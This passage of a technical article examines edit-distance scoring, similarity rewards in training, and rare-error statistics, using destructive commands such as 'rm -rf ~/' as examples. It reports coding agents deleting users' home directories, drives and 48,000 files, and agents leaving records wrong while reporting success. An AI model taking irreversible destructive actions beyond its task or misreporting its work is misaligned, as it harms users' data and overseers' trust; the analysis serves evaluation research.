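| Updating a skip list | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Merging disjoint sets | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Building a suffix tree | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A wrong answer to the tree-depth question scored zero because a wrong single digit shares no characters with the right one. A long answer nearly always shares some characters with the reference answer. Some of this overlap is real progress, such as a list that is correct up to the last few items, but some of it is only punctuation. He and colleagues give the example of a correct answer [1,3,6], for which [3,1,6] is clearly a better attempt than [0,0,0]. If the score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string, [3,1,6] scores 5/7, or 0.71, and [0,0,0] scores 4/7, or 0.57. Every number in [0,0,0] is wrong, so all of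 its credit comes from brackets and commas.

This credit for formatting is hard to avoid in structured outputs. He and colleagues used a feature that forces a model's answer into a fixed JSON format, and found no violations in 1,620 trials. Every answer therefore had the right kind of brackets, whether or not its content was correct.

The suffix tree is the best case in the table for partial credit. GPT-4.1 never built one correctly, so exact match could not show whether a newer model that also failed every time was getting closer. But partial credit can also hide a difference that exact match reveals. The skip list and the disjoint sets have the same Levenshtein score, though the model was right more than three times as often on the skip list. He and colleagues therefore take what seems the right approach, reporting exact match as their main result and keeping Levenshtein similarity as a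 secondary score, mainly for comparing models on the same task with answers of the same length.

### Similarity as a training reward

Partial credit can matter even more in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for each task, a program gives each output a reward, and training makes the outputs with high rewards more likely. One common method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for the task's outputs from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If every output gets 0, the model learns nothing from that task, and this happens under exact match whenever no output is perfect.

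A 2025 experiment compared partial credit with exact match. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to fix problems that users had reported in public software projects. The reference answer for each problem was the patch, or set of code changes, that a human developer had written. For the first version, an output in the wrong format received a reward of −1, and any other output received a score from 0 to 1 based on its similarity to the human patch. They trained the second version the same way, except that a correctly formatted patch received 1 if it matched the human patch exactly and 0 otherwise.

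| Reward | Outputs in the correct format | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Both versions were given the names of the files that needed changing, and the test was whether the patched software worked. The similarity reward led to fixes for 29 more of the 500 test problems, a gain of 5.8 percentage points. The difference in format was small, so most of the gain must have come from better patches.

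The average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training, yet the model trained on it fixed 29% of the test problems. The training and test problems were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many patches worked and got no reward because they differed from the developer's fix. A similarity reward only partly solves this, because a working patch that looks very different from the human one still gets a low reward. The researchers warned that this could discourage the model from exploring other solutions.

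Their similarity function is related to edit distance but uses SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool. It finds the longest block that two strings share, then looks for further shared blocks to the left and right of it. The score is twice the number of matched characters divided by the total length of both strings. This is close to the variant of edit distance that allows only insertions and deletions, but the block search can miss the best alignment, and the score can depend on the order of the strings. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25 and "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5, while the edit similarity is 0.25 in both directions.

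The experiment compared similarity with exact match, which is a very weak baseline for code. A reward based on running tests can also be all or nothing and still work well. Together AI describes DeepSWE, a coding model that got a positive reward only if its final answer passed every test. After 200 training steps, its success rate on the same kind of problem had risen from 23% to 42%. This probably worked because the model could already solve some of the problems when training began, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the model almost never earns it.

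Tests are not always available, though. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on training software agents, argues that the need for good tests limits how much code can be used for training, and that unreliable tests give unreliable rewards. Code completion is a clearer example, since a suggested half-line of code often can't be run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called IRCoCo that uses edit similarity for this task. It trains a second model to predict the edit similarity and related scores that a completion will get, so that the completion model can receive feedback after each token instead of only at the end.

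### Text and meaning

If similarity is a useful reward, comparing what two patches do may be better than comparing how they are written. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried both with a 14-billion-parameter model. They measured lexical similarity by comparing the text of the patches, as in the 2025 experiment, and semantic similarity with a score from Kimi-Dev-72B, a larger coding model. They also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero.

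These are the percentages of problems that each version fixed. "Average" is the success rate over four attempts, and "any" is the share of problems that at least one of the four attempts fixed.

| Reward | Correct files given: average | Correct files given: any | Files found by search: average | Files found by search: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
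| Lexical | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Lexical, low scores set to 0 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Semantic | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Semantic, low scores set to 0 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

Without the cut-off, semantic similarity did better than lexical similarity in every column, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Removing low scores improved results with the lexical reward in every column, but made results with the semantic reward slightly worse in three of the four. Wang and colleagues concluded that lexical similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide for training, while semantic similarity remains useful even when the code looks quite different.

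The cut-off makes sense because two unrelated patches to the same file can share variable names, punctuation and common phrases, so the difference between a similarity of 0.2 and one of 0.3 may be mostly chance. Without it, GRPO would still treat the second patch as better. ANLS uses the same cut-off for a similar reason, to stop unrelated words from earning credit for shared letters.

But the evidence is weak. The cut-off raised the lexical reward's averages by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is one or two problems out of 500. The "average" and "any" columns also come from the same attempts, so the four results are not independent. Another training run could easily give a different order. The table is better evidence that the choice between these rewards made little difference for this model. Lexical similarity also takes far less compute, because it doesn't require running a 72-billion-parameter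 model on every patch.

### Rewards for dangerous near misses

A similarity reward gives a patch close to the reference answer nearly as much credit as the reference answer itself. That is reasonable when the difference is a typing error that a programmer would spot at once, but not when the patch reverses a security check.

Suppose a model writes four patches for the same problem. One is identical to the reference answer, one is almost identical but has a dangerous error, and the other two are poor attempts. The table shows their rewards, and the values that GRPO uses after it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

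| Patch | Similarity reward | After GRPO | Exact-match reward | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | +1.02 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Dangerous near miss | 0.98 | +0.97 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Poor attempt | 0.30 | −0.86 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Poor attempt | 0.20 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on similarity makes the dangerous patch more likely, by almost as much as the correct one, whereas training on exact match makes it less likely. A safe patch that solves the problem differently might have a similarity of only 0.6, and would score lower than the dangerous one.

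The effect may not last. If the model improves until it writes one correct patch and three near misses with a similarity of 0.98, GRPO gives the correct patch +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, the same as with exact match. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.02 count as much as a gap of 1. So a similarity reward can teach a model to get the last character right if its other outputs are equally close and it sometimes writes the correct patch.

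All of this follows from the formulas, but neither of the two training experiments tested it. They measured how many problems the models fixed but didn't sort the failures by how much damage they would do, so we don't know whether training on similarity made dangerous near misses more or less common. The higher repair rates do show that the models learned something useful overall from the reward.

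Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward wherever they exist, with similarity only as a supplement. They advise against simply adding the two together, because a high similarity score could then make up for a failed test. If a patch that failed a test got no credit for similarity, the dangerous patch above would receive 0, as long as a test caught the error.

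## Why can a one-character error do great damage?

Edit distance counts every symbol equally, but some symbols affect the software that runs the output far more than others. A command shell, the program that carries out typed commands, skips comments and most extra spaces, but a single slash can change which part of the disk it deletes. The effect of a single substitution also depends on its position. Changing the last digit of 100 to 9 adds 9, while changing the first digit to 9 adds 800.

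### Five pairs

The table below compares five outputs with their reference answers. Each score is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string.

| Reference answer | Output | Score | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ./build` | `rm -rf /build` | 1/14 = 0.071 | Deletes a different folder |
| `{"tool":"pay","amount":100}` | `{"tool":"pay","amount":1000}` | 1/28 = 0.036 | Pays ten times too much |
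| `DELETE FROM users WHERE id=7;` | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id>7;` | 1/29 = 0.034 | Deletes every user numbered above 7 |
| `{"tool":"pay","amount":100}` | `{"tool": "pay", "amount": 100}` | 3/30 = 0.100 | None |
| `DELETE FROM users WHERE id=7;` | `DELETE FROM users;` | 11/29 = 0.379 | Deletes every user |

In the first pair, "rm" is the Unix command for deleting files, and "-rf" makes it delete a folder and everything in it without asking. The path "./build" means the "build" folder inside the current folder. Programmers often delete and recreate this folder. Without the dot, the path means a "build" folder at the top of the disk, which may belong to something else.

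The third pair is two versions of a database command that deletes users. In a table of 100,000 users numbered from 1, the version with "id=7" deletes one user and the version with "id>7" deletes 99,993.

The harmless output has a worse score than the first three harmful ones, so any cut-off that accepts the extra spaces also accepts the wrong folder, the wrong payment and the mass deletion. Harmless changes to shell commands can also score worse than harmful ones. `rm -rf build` normally does the same thing as `rm -rf ./build`, but it is two deletions away and scores 2/14, or 0.143, twice the score of the command that deletes the wrong folder.

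Leaving out the WHERE clause gives an edit distance as large as 0.379 only because the clause is long. Changing "id=7" to "id>0" also deletes every user, if the IDs start at 1, but the distance is just 2/29, or 0.069. Even 0.379 is fairly good by some standards. The ANLS score, which falls to 0 once half the characters are wrong, would be 0.62 for the command without the WHERE clause, although that command empties the table.

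### Why a small distance doesn't limit the harm

No cut-off above zero can rule out such errors. Adding the same 986-character comment to the end of both commands in the first pair brings the longer one to 1,000 characters and lowers the score to 0.001. An evaluator that accepts scores of 0.001 or less would then accept the wrong command, which still deletes the same folder because the shell ignores the comment. A longer comment would bring the score under any other cut-off above zero. Real scripts often reach 1,000 characters, and a single error of this kind is even harder to see in an average over many outputs.

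A limit on edit distance limits harm only if no single edit can add more than some fixed amount of harm, K. An output with a score of s is s × L edits from the reference, where L is the length of the longer of the two, so its errors could add at most K × s × L. The assumption of a fixed K may be roughly true of spelling mistakes in a letter, since a reader can usually work out what the writer meant. It fails for payments, because one extra digit multiplies the amount by about ten, whatever the amount is. It also fails for file deletions, where the harm from one edit depends on how many files are in the folder.

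Error-correcting codes, Levenshtein's original field, address this problem by keeping valid messages several edits apart. A small error then produces an invalid message, which the receiver can detect and sometimes repair. Payment card numbers use a simple version of this idea. The last digit is a check digit, chosen so that changing any one digit makes the number invalid. The amounts, paths and order numbers in commands usually have no such protection. Changing one digit of an amount nearly always gives another valid amount, so the payment still goes through.

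This is why the errors that look worst to a programmer are often the safest. If a model leaves the final brace off a tool call, the software rejects the call, so nobody loses money.

### Risky positions

Some parts of a structured output are much more dangerous to get wrong than others. These made-up examples each contain one edit:

| Position | Reference answer | Output | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
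| Negation | `if (!banned) login();` | `if (banned) login();` | 0.048 | Only banned users can log in |
| Digit | `refund(50)` | `refund(950)` | 0.091 | Refunds 19 times too much |
| Decimal point | `{"price":19.99}` | `{"price":1999}` | 0.067 | Charges 100 times too much |
| Unit | `{"dose":"5 mg"}` | `{"dose":"5 g"}` | 0.067 | Gives 1,000 times the dose |
| Comparison | `if temp > 90: stop()` | `if temp < 90: stop()` | 0.050 | Keeps a machine running when it overheats |
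| Path | `rm -rf /home/ana/tmp` | `rm -rf /home/ana/ tmp` | 0.048 | Deletes all of Ana's files |
| Flag | `git clean -n` | `git clean -f` | 0.083 | Deletes files instead of listing them |
| Recipient | `{"to":"ana@example.com"}` | `{"to":"ann@example.com"}` | 0.042 | Sends the message to somebody else |
| Identifier | `cancel_order(10482)` | `cancel_order(10483)` | 0.053 | Cancels another order |

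The stray space in the path example makes the shell treat "/home/ana/" and "tmp" as two separate things to delete, while spaces between the entries of a JSON object have no effect. Because the same character can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another, an evaluator can't fix the score by giving some characters more weight than others. The score would have to depend on what each part of the output is for. Researchers can test whether a metric accounts for this by adding errors like these to correct outputs.

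The direction of the error matters as well. If a payment should be 100, then 10 and 1,000 are both one edit away from the correct amount. Paying 10 is annoying, but the sender can pay the other 90 later, whereas a recipient who gets 1,000 may not return the extra 900.

Flags, the short options after a command, cause trouble partly because their names give little idea of how much they do. In Robocopy, a Windows program for copying folders, the option "/E" copies a folder with all its subfolders. The option "/MIR" does the same but also deletes anything in the destination that isn't in the source. Microsoft describes a customer who used "/MIR" to back up a drive to a folder that already contained files, lost some of them, and felt the program should have asked first. Changing "/E" to "/MIR" in that backup command would take three edits in 35 characters, or 0.086 edits per character.

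### Deletions by coding agents

Several people have lost files in 2026 to coding agents, which are models that write commands and run them on a user's computer. Most accounts come from the users themselves, often in Reddit posts that news sites repeated. People rarely post about a clean-up that went well, so we can't tell from these cases how common such accidents are. None of the cases had a reference answer, so nobody could have computed an edit distance at the time. Any scores below compare the agent's command with one that would probably have been right.

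The case closest to a literal one-character error happened in February, when a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a script to remove temporary Python folders. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, explains that the script ran in PowerShell, the newer of two Windows command shells, and passed a deletion command to the older one. The folder's path needed quotation marks within text that was already quoted. In PowerShell, each inner mark needs a backtick before it, but the script used a backslash. Gizmochina (2026) reports that this reduced the path to a single backslash, which Windows reads as the top of the current drive. The command was also set to delete everything without asking, and the user lost project files and other data on the F: drive.

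A similar report on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, gives the exact command. Here it is, followed by the same command with backticks:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q `"qa,comma`""
```

The two differ by two substitutions in 33 characters, which gives a score of 0.061. The agent wanted to delete a small test folder, "qa,comma". The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, and almost everything in the surrounding project folder was gone. The user suspected that the two shells had garbled the folder's name, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

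A person checking these commands could easily miss the problem. Support staff at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, discussed a similar case in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. They agreed that asking users to approve each command doesn't help much here, because the command "looks fine right up until the path resolves to the drive root".

An error can also be easy to see and still have a low score. In December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command that Willison (2025) quotes:

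```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are folders in an old project that the user wanted to tidy. The last, "~/", means the user's whole home directory, so the command deleted most of the files on their Mac. If the reference answer is the same command without the last item, the score is 3/31, or 0.097. The three harmless spaces in the payment call scored slightly worse.

In the August case, the model probably misunderstood a path rather than mistyping it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that a developer asked the model for a backup. The model decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it with `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, but that was the developer's own profile folder. The model then replied, "Sorry, typo." Tom's Hardware suggests that the model expected a Windows-style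 path, "C:\Users\", and mistook the Unix-style version for the misplaced backup. If so, the model typed the path it intended and was wrong about what was there. Had the backup been in a subfolder named "backup", the right command would have been seven characters longer, a score of 7/31, or 0.226. Cutting the end off a path makes it cover more files, so an unfinished path can do more damage than a wrong one.

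Later that month, Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory while an agent was testing a tool meant to make deletion safer. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) says he was tired of agents filling the temporary folder, "/tmp", and asked Claude Fable to build a system to clear it. During a review, Anthropic's safety classifier switched the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. This model identified the risk that "/tmp" might contain symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere, and that deleting through a link could destroy those files. It therefore wrote a script intended to delete only things in "/tmp". To prove that the script would refuse anything else, the model told it to delete the home directory, and the script did.

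Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The developer, Guillemot, stopped the process too late but recovered most of his files, according to PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*. The delete command was deliberate, because it was meant to test a script that should have blocked it. The real mistake was to run that test on files that mattered, but the script also had a fault. Tom's Hardware blames a "variable collision", which presumably means that the script used the same variable name for two things. A programmer can often fix that by changing a few characters.

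### The 48,000 files

Another large deletion happened in September, but a wrong character does not seem to have caused it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that a developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. One of the tasks was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The new script left the junctions alone but followed them and deleted what they led to, which was the live project.

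The script took 103 seconds and, according to its log, deleted 55,550 files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218, or 87%, were live files. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer has since deleted the original post.

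If the mirror had contained only ordinary folders, the same script would have deleted 7,332 unwanted files, as intended. An evaluator comparing the script with a reference answer character by character could not have told these two outcomes apart.

### The same command on another machine

The damage from even the first pair in this section depends on the machine. If there is no `build` folder at the top of the disk, `rm -rf /build` does nothing. On a server that keeps its work there, it could delete months of it. Likewise, Robocopy's `/MIR` and `/E` options have the same effect when the destination is empty.

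Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from a November 2025 bug report. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. `rm -rf \~`, one character longer, would have removed the right folder. The score is 1/9, or 0.111, which is higher than most of the others here only because the command is so short.

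A command can also match the reference answer exactly, with an edit distance of 0, and still do great damage. Suppose the reference answer is `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, which empties whatever folder the variable DIR names. If DIR is "/srv/cache", the command clears a cache. If an earlier step failed and left DIR empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting everything on the disk that it has permission to delete.

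The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes an agent that ran `rm -rf /*` on a Windows computer with Linux running inside it. The Windows drives appear as folders within Linux in this setup, so the deletion also reached the C: and D: drives. On a computer with only Linux, the same command would have destroyed one system instead of two. The blog is not a strong source, but the mechanism it describes is real.

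The machine's setup can also limit the damage. Docker sells sandboxes, sealed-off environments in which an agent can access only the files for its current task. Inside one, "~/" refers to the agent's workspace instead of the user's real home directory, so the command that wiped the Mac would have deleted only the workspace, though its edit-distance score would be the same. Docker has an obvious interest in telling this story, and a user with unsaved work in the sandbox would still lose it.

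## How do averages hide rare errors?

A few dangerous errors barely change the average distance over a large test set. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 payment calls, and the right call is always `{"tool":"pay","amount":100}`. System A gets 9,990 calls exactly right but pays 1,000 instead of 100 in the other ten. System B always pays the right amount but adds three harmless spaces to every call. As in the previous section, each overpayment scores 1/28 and each System B call scores 3/30.

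| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.000036 | 0.100 |
| Exact match | 99.9% | 0% |
| Money overpaid | 9,000 | 0 |

B's mean distance is 2,800 times A's, though only A loses money. A also scores better on exact match, so partial credit doesn't explain the result. Even if A overpaid on all 10,000 calls and lost 9 million, its mean distance would be 0.036, still lower than B's.

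Averaging is part of the problem, but the larger problem is that the evaluators averaged edits instead of money. The average loss is 0.90 per call for A and nothing for B, and a finance department would notice that difference.

### Expected harm

The expected harm of a call is the probability of each type of error times its cost, added up over all types. If a call has at most one error, the mean distance has the same form:

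```
expected harm = p1 × c1 + p2 × c2 + ...
mean distance = p1 × d1 + p2 × d2 + ...
```

Here p is the probability of a type of error, c is its cost and d is its normalised edit distance. Mean distance is proportional to expected harm if the ratio c/d is the same for every type of error. This ratio is 900 ÷ (1/28) = 25,200 for the overpayments and 0 for the extra spaces.

Mean distance can also track harm if every type of error becomes rarer or more common by the same factor. If a new version makes half as many errors of each type, mean distance and expected harm both halve. But a new version can easily change the mix of errors. Suppose the old version adds three spaces to 10% of calls and overpays on 0.1%, while the new one never adds spaces but overpays on 0.2%. Mean distance falls by more than 99% even though expected harm doubles.

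Software outside the model can also stop an error before it causes harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and by the average severity of that harm. For A, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1 × 900, or 0.90 per call. If a spending limit blocked nine in ten of the overpayments, the expected harm would fall to 0.09, but the edit distance would stay the same.

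Expected harm is itself an average, so it can hide a disaster. If one error in ten million calls costs 9 million, the expected harm is also 0.90 per call. A company can probably absorb ten overpayments of 900 each, but it may not survive losing 9 million at once. Srivastava therefore applies stricter rules wherever the possible harm is severe or irreversible, even if a safeguard makes it unlikely.

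*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to score the safety of agents. Each broken rule gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is 1 minus the product of the average severity and the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule. An agent that does something severe in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that does something minor in 4%, which is reasonable only if a severe error is just four times as bad as a minor one. The paper keeps this score out of its overall average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time could otherwise look good.

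### Medians, percentiles and the worst case

Evaluators sometimes report a median or a high percentile alongside the mean. For A, the median and the 99th percentile are both 0, and the largest distance is 0.036. For B, all three are 0.100. A's largest distance is smaller than B's smallest, so no summary of the distances can rank B above A unless it treats larger distances as better.

High percentiles and worst cases help find long errors, such as the badly garbled outliers from the log parsers, but they don't help when the harmful error is a short edit.

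Edit distance also affects which outputs people check by hand. Suppose a system makes 10,000 calls, of which 500 have three extra spaces and ten overpay. A reviewer who starts with the largest distances reads 500 harmless calls before reaching the first overpayment. A random sample of 100 calls has only about a 10% chance of including an overpayment. Sampling from the 510 calls that differ from the reference answer would be better, because 100 of those would include about two overpayments on average.

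### The rule of three

A critical error is one that can mislead a user or cause serious harm, however few characters it changes. Suppose the evaluators check the amounts directly and find no critical errors in 1,000 independent calls. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of 1,000 clean calls is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. At any higher rate, at least 95% of such tests would find an error, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors per million calls.

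For n trials with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it for side effects that no patient in a clinical trial had.

| Clean independent calls | 95% upper bound | Errors per million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
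| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If A overpays on one call in 1,000, a test of 1,000 calls has a 37% chance of finding no overpayments. When a test finds critical errors, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten. With ten errors in 10,000 calls, A has an upper bound of 0.17%, compared with 0.03% for B, which had none.

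A test with no failures can still be good evidence about fairly common errors. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong that evidence is for a test of 520 harmful prompts. A result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

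### Repeated runs and correlated errors

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a team has 50 test payments and runs each one 20 times, with no critical errors. If failures are pure chance, the runs count as 1,000 independent trials and the bound is 0.3%. But if a payment that fails once fails every time, the other 19 runs add no information, and the bound is about 6%. Most systems are probably somewhere between these extremes.

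Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty in an average success rate:

```
variance of the average = (V + W/N) / M
```

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs of each task. V measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and W measures the chance variation between runs of the same task. Adding runs shrinks only the W/N term, while adding tasks shrinks the V term too. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 0.025, which is far too small. The 400 runs gave about as much information as 47 independent runs.

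Evaluators can make the upper bound on an error rate look better just by counting smaller units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing AI evaluators, reports no false alarms from 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. Counting each component's conditions separately turns the same data into 54 cases and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the more cautious count of 20 components.

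Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that invoices from one supplier may not be independent. If a supplier's layout makes a model misread the total on one invoice, the model may misread it on all of that supplier's invoices. A test on 1,000 invoices from ten suppliers could therefore be closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000.

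An agent's actions can also depend on one another. If an agent saves the wrong account number and then makes ten payments to it, one mistake causes ten losses. Evaluators should count whole sessions when calculating the upper bound, but count all ten payments when estimating the expected harm.

Errors can also cluster around a particular input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would miss most of these errors, however many times the evaluators ran it. A payment model might fail only on amounts with a comma, and a test set without such amounts would never reveal the problem.

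### Consistency over repeated runs

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show whether an agent can reliably repeat a task. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. A run succeeded only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. These are the results for three of the models:

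| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so it could do most of them but could rarely do them every time.

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on 47.5%, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. This is strong evidence that runs of the same task are not independent. Even when the model succeeds in all 20 runs of a task, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as about 14%.

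The average also hides how a model fails. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar average success rates, 66.5% and 65.4%. Li and colleagues classified 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's as wrong updates, in which the agent changes a record but leaves it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. That is about 0.7% of all runs for Claude Opus 5 and 2.9% for GPT-5.4, a fourfold difference. This difference may matter more than the one-point gap in average success, because a refund to the wrong customer is usually worse than a refund that never happens. The true rates could be higher, because Li and colleagues put each failure in only one category and may have counted some wrong updates as tool errors.

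Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks and found that models often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases. They measured consistency partly by edit distance, treating each action as a symbol and comparing the sequences from different runs. A harmful action can barely change this distance. If one run has 19 actions and another has the same 19 followed by the deletion of a customer's account, the distance is only 1/20, or 0.05. In their customer-service benchmark, models most often broke the rule against charging or refunding the wrong amount.

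### Estimating rare failures

Kim and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would need about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Several recent methods need far fewer runs because they sample more heavily where failures are most likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 1% of payments have a comma in the amount, and the model gets a tenth of these wrong and all others right. Its true error rate is 0.1%, so evaluators would find one error on average in a random test of 1,000 payments. If they instead test 500 payments with commas and 500 without, they will find about 50. Commas are 50 times as common in this test as in real use, so each error counts as 1/50 of an error. The estimate is 50 × 1/50 ÷ 1,000, which is again 0.1%, but much more precise because it is based on 50 errors instead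 of one.

Kim and colleagues automated the search for inputs that cause failures, and in the best case needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. On one problem, two models scored above 99.9%, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.061% against 0.025%). The method needs some failures to learn from, though, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where they saw too few.

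A model can also fail only rarely on a single prompt, because its answer can differ each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each 10,000 times. To estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have.

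In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a prompt makes a model write far too much, using only the model's answers. They raise the length threshold in steps. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the next and a tenth of those pass the last, the estimated probability is one in 1,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations, though the researchers warn that their artificial prompts don't give the rates to expect in real use. The method works because answers can get gradually longer. Edit distance would guide a search for overpayments poorly, because a call that is further from the reference answer is not necessarily closer to an overpayment.

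Developers with enough real traffic can test on that instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This was mostly because the test environment differed from the real one. Forecasts within a factor of five may be accurate enough for deciding what to fix first, but a company that loses money on every error would want a wide safety margin.

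### What to report beside the mean

A few extra numbers would have shown the difference between A and B:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 99.9% | 0% |
| Distribution of distances | 9,990 at 0, 10 at 0.036 | 10,000 at 0.100 |
| Critical errors | 10 in 10,000 | 0 in 10,000 |
| 95% upper bound on critical errors | 0.17% | 0.03% |

B does better than A only in the last two rows, but exact match and the distribution are still useful. They show that A made only ten errors, all the same size, so somebody could read them quickly. They also show that B differs from the reference answer in the same way every time, which suggests a formatting habit.

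Reports should always give the number of trials beside the number of critical errors. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported rate of 0% does not show that there were no errors unless the report gives the number of trials or the rounding method. For example, four errors in 1,000 trials round to 0%. If some trials repeat the same task, the report should also give the number of different tasks.

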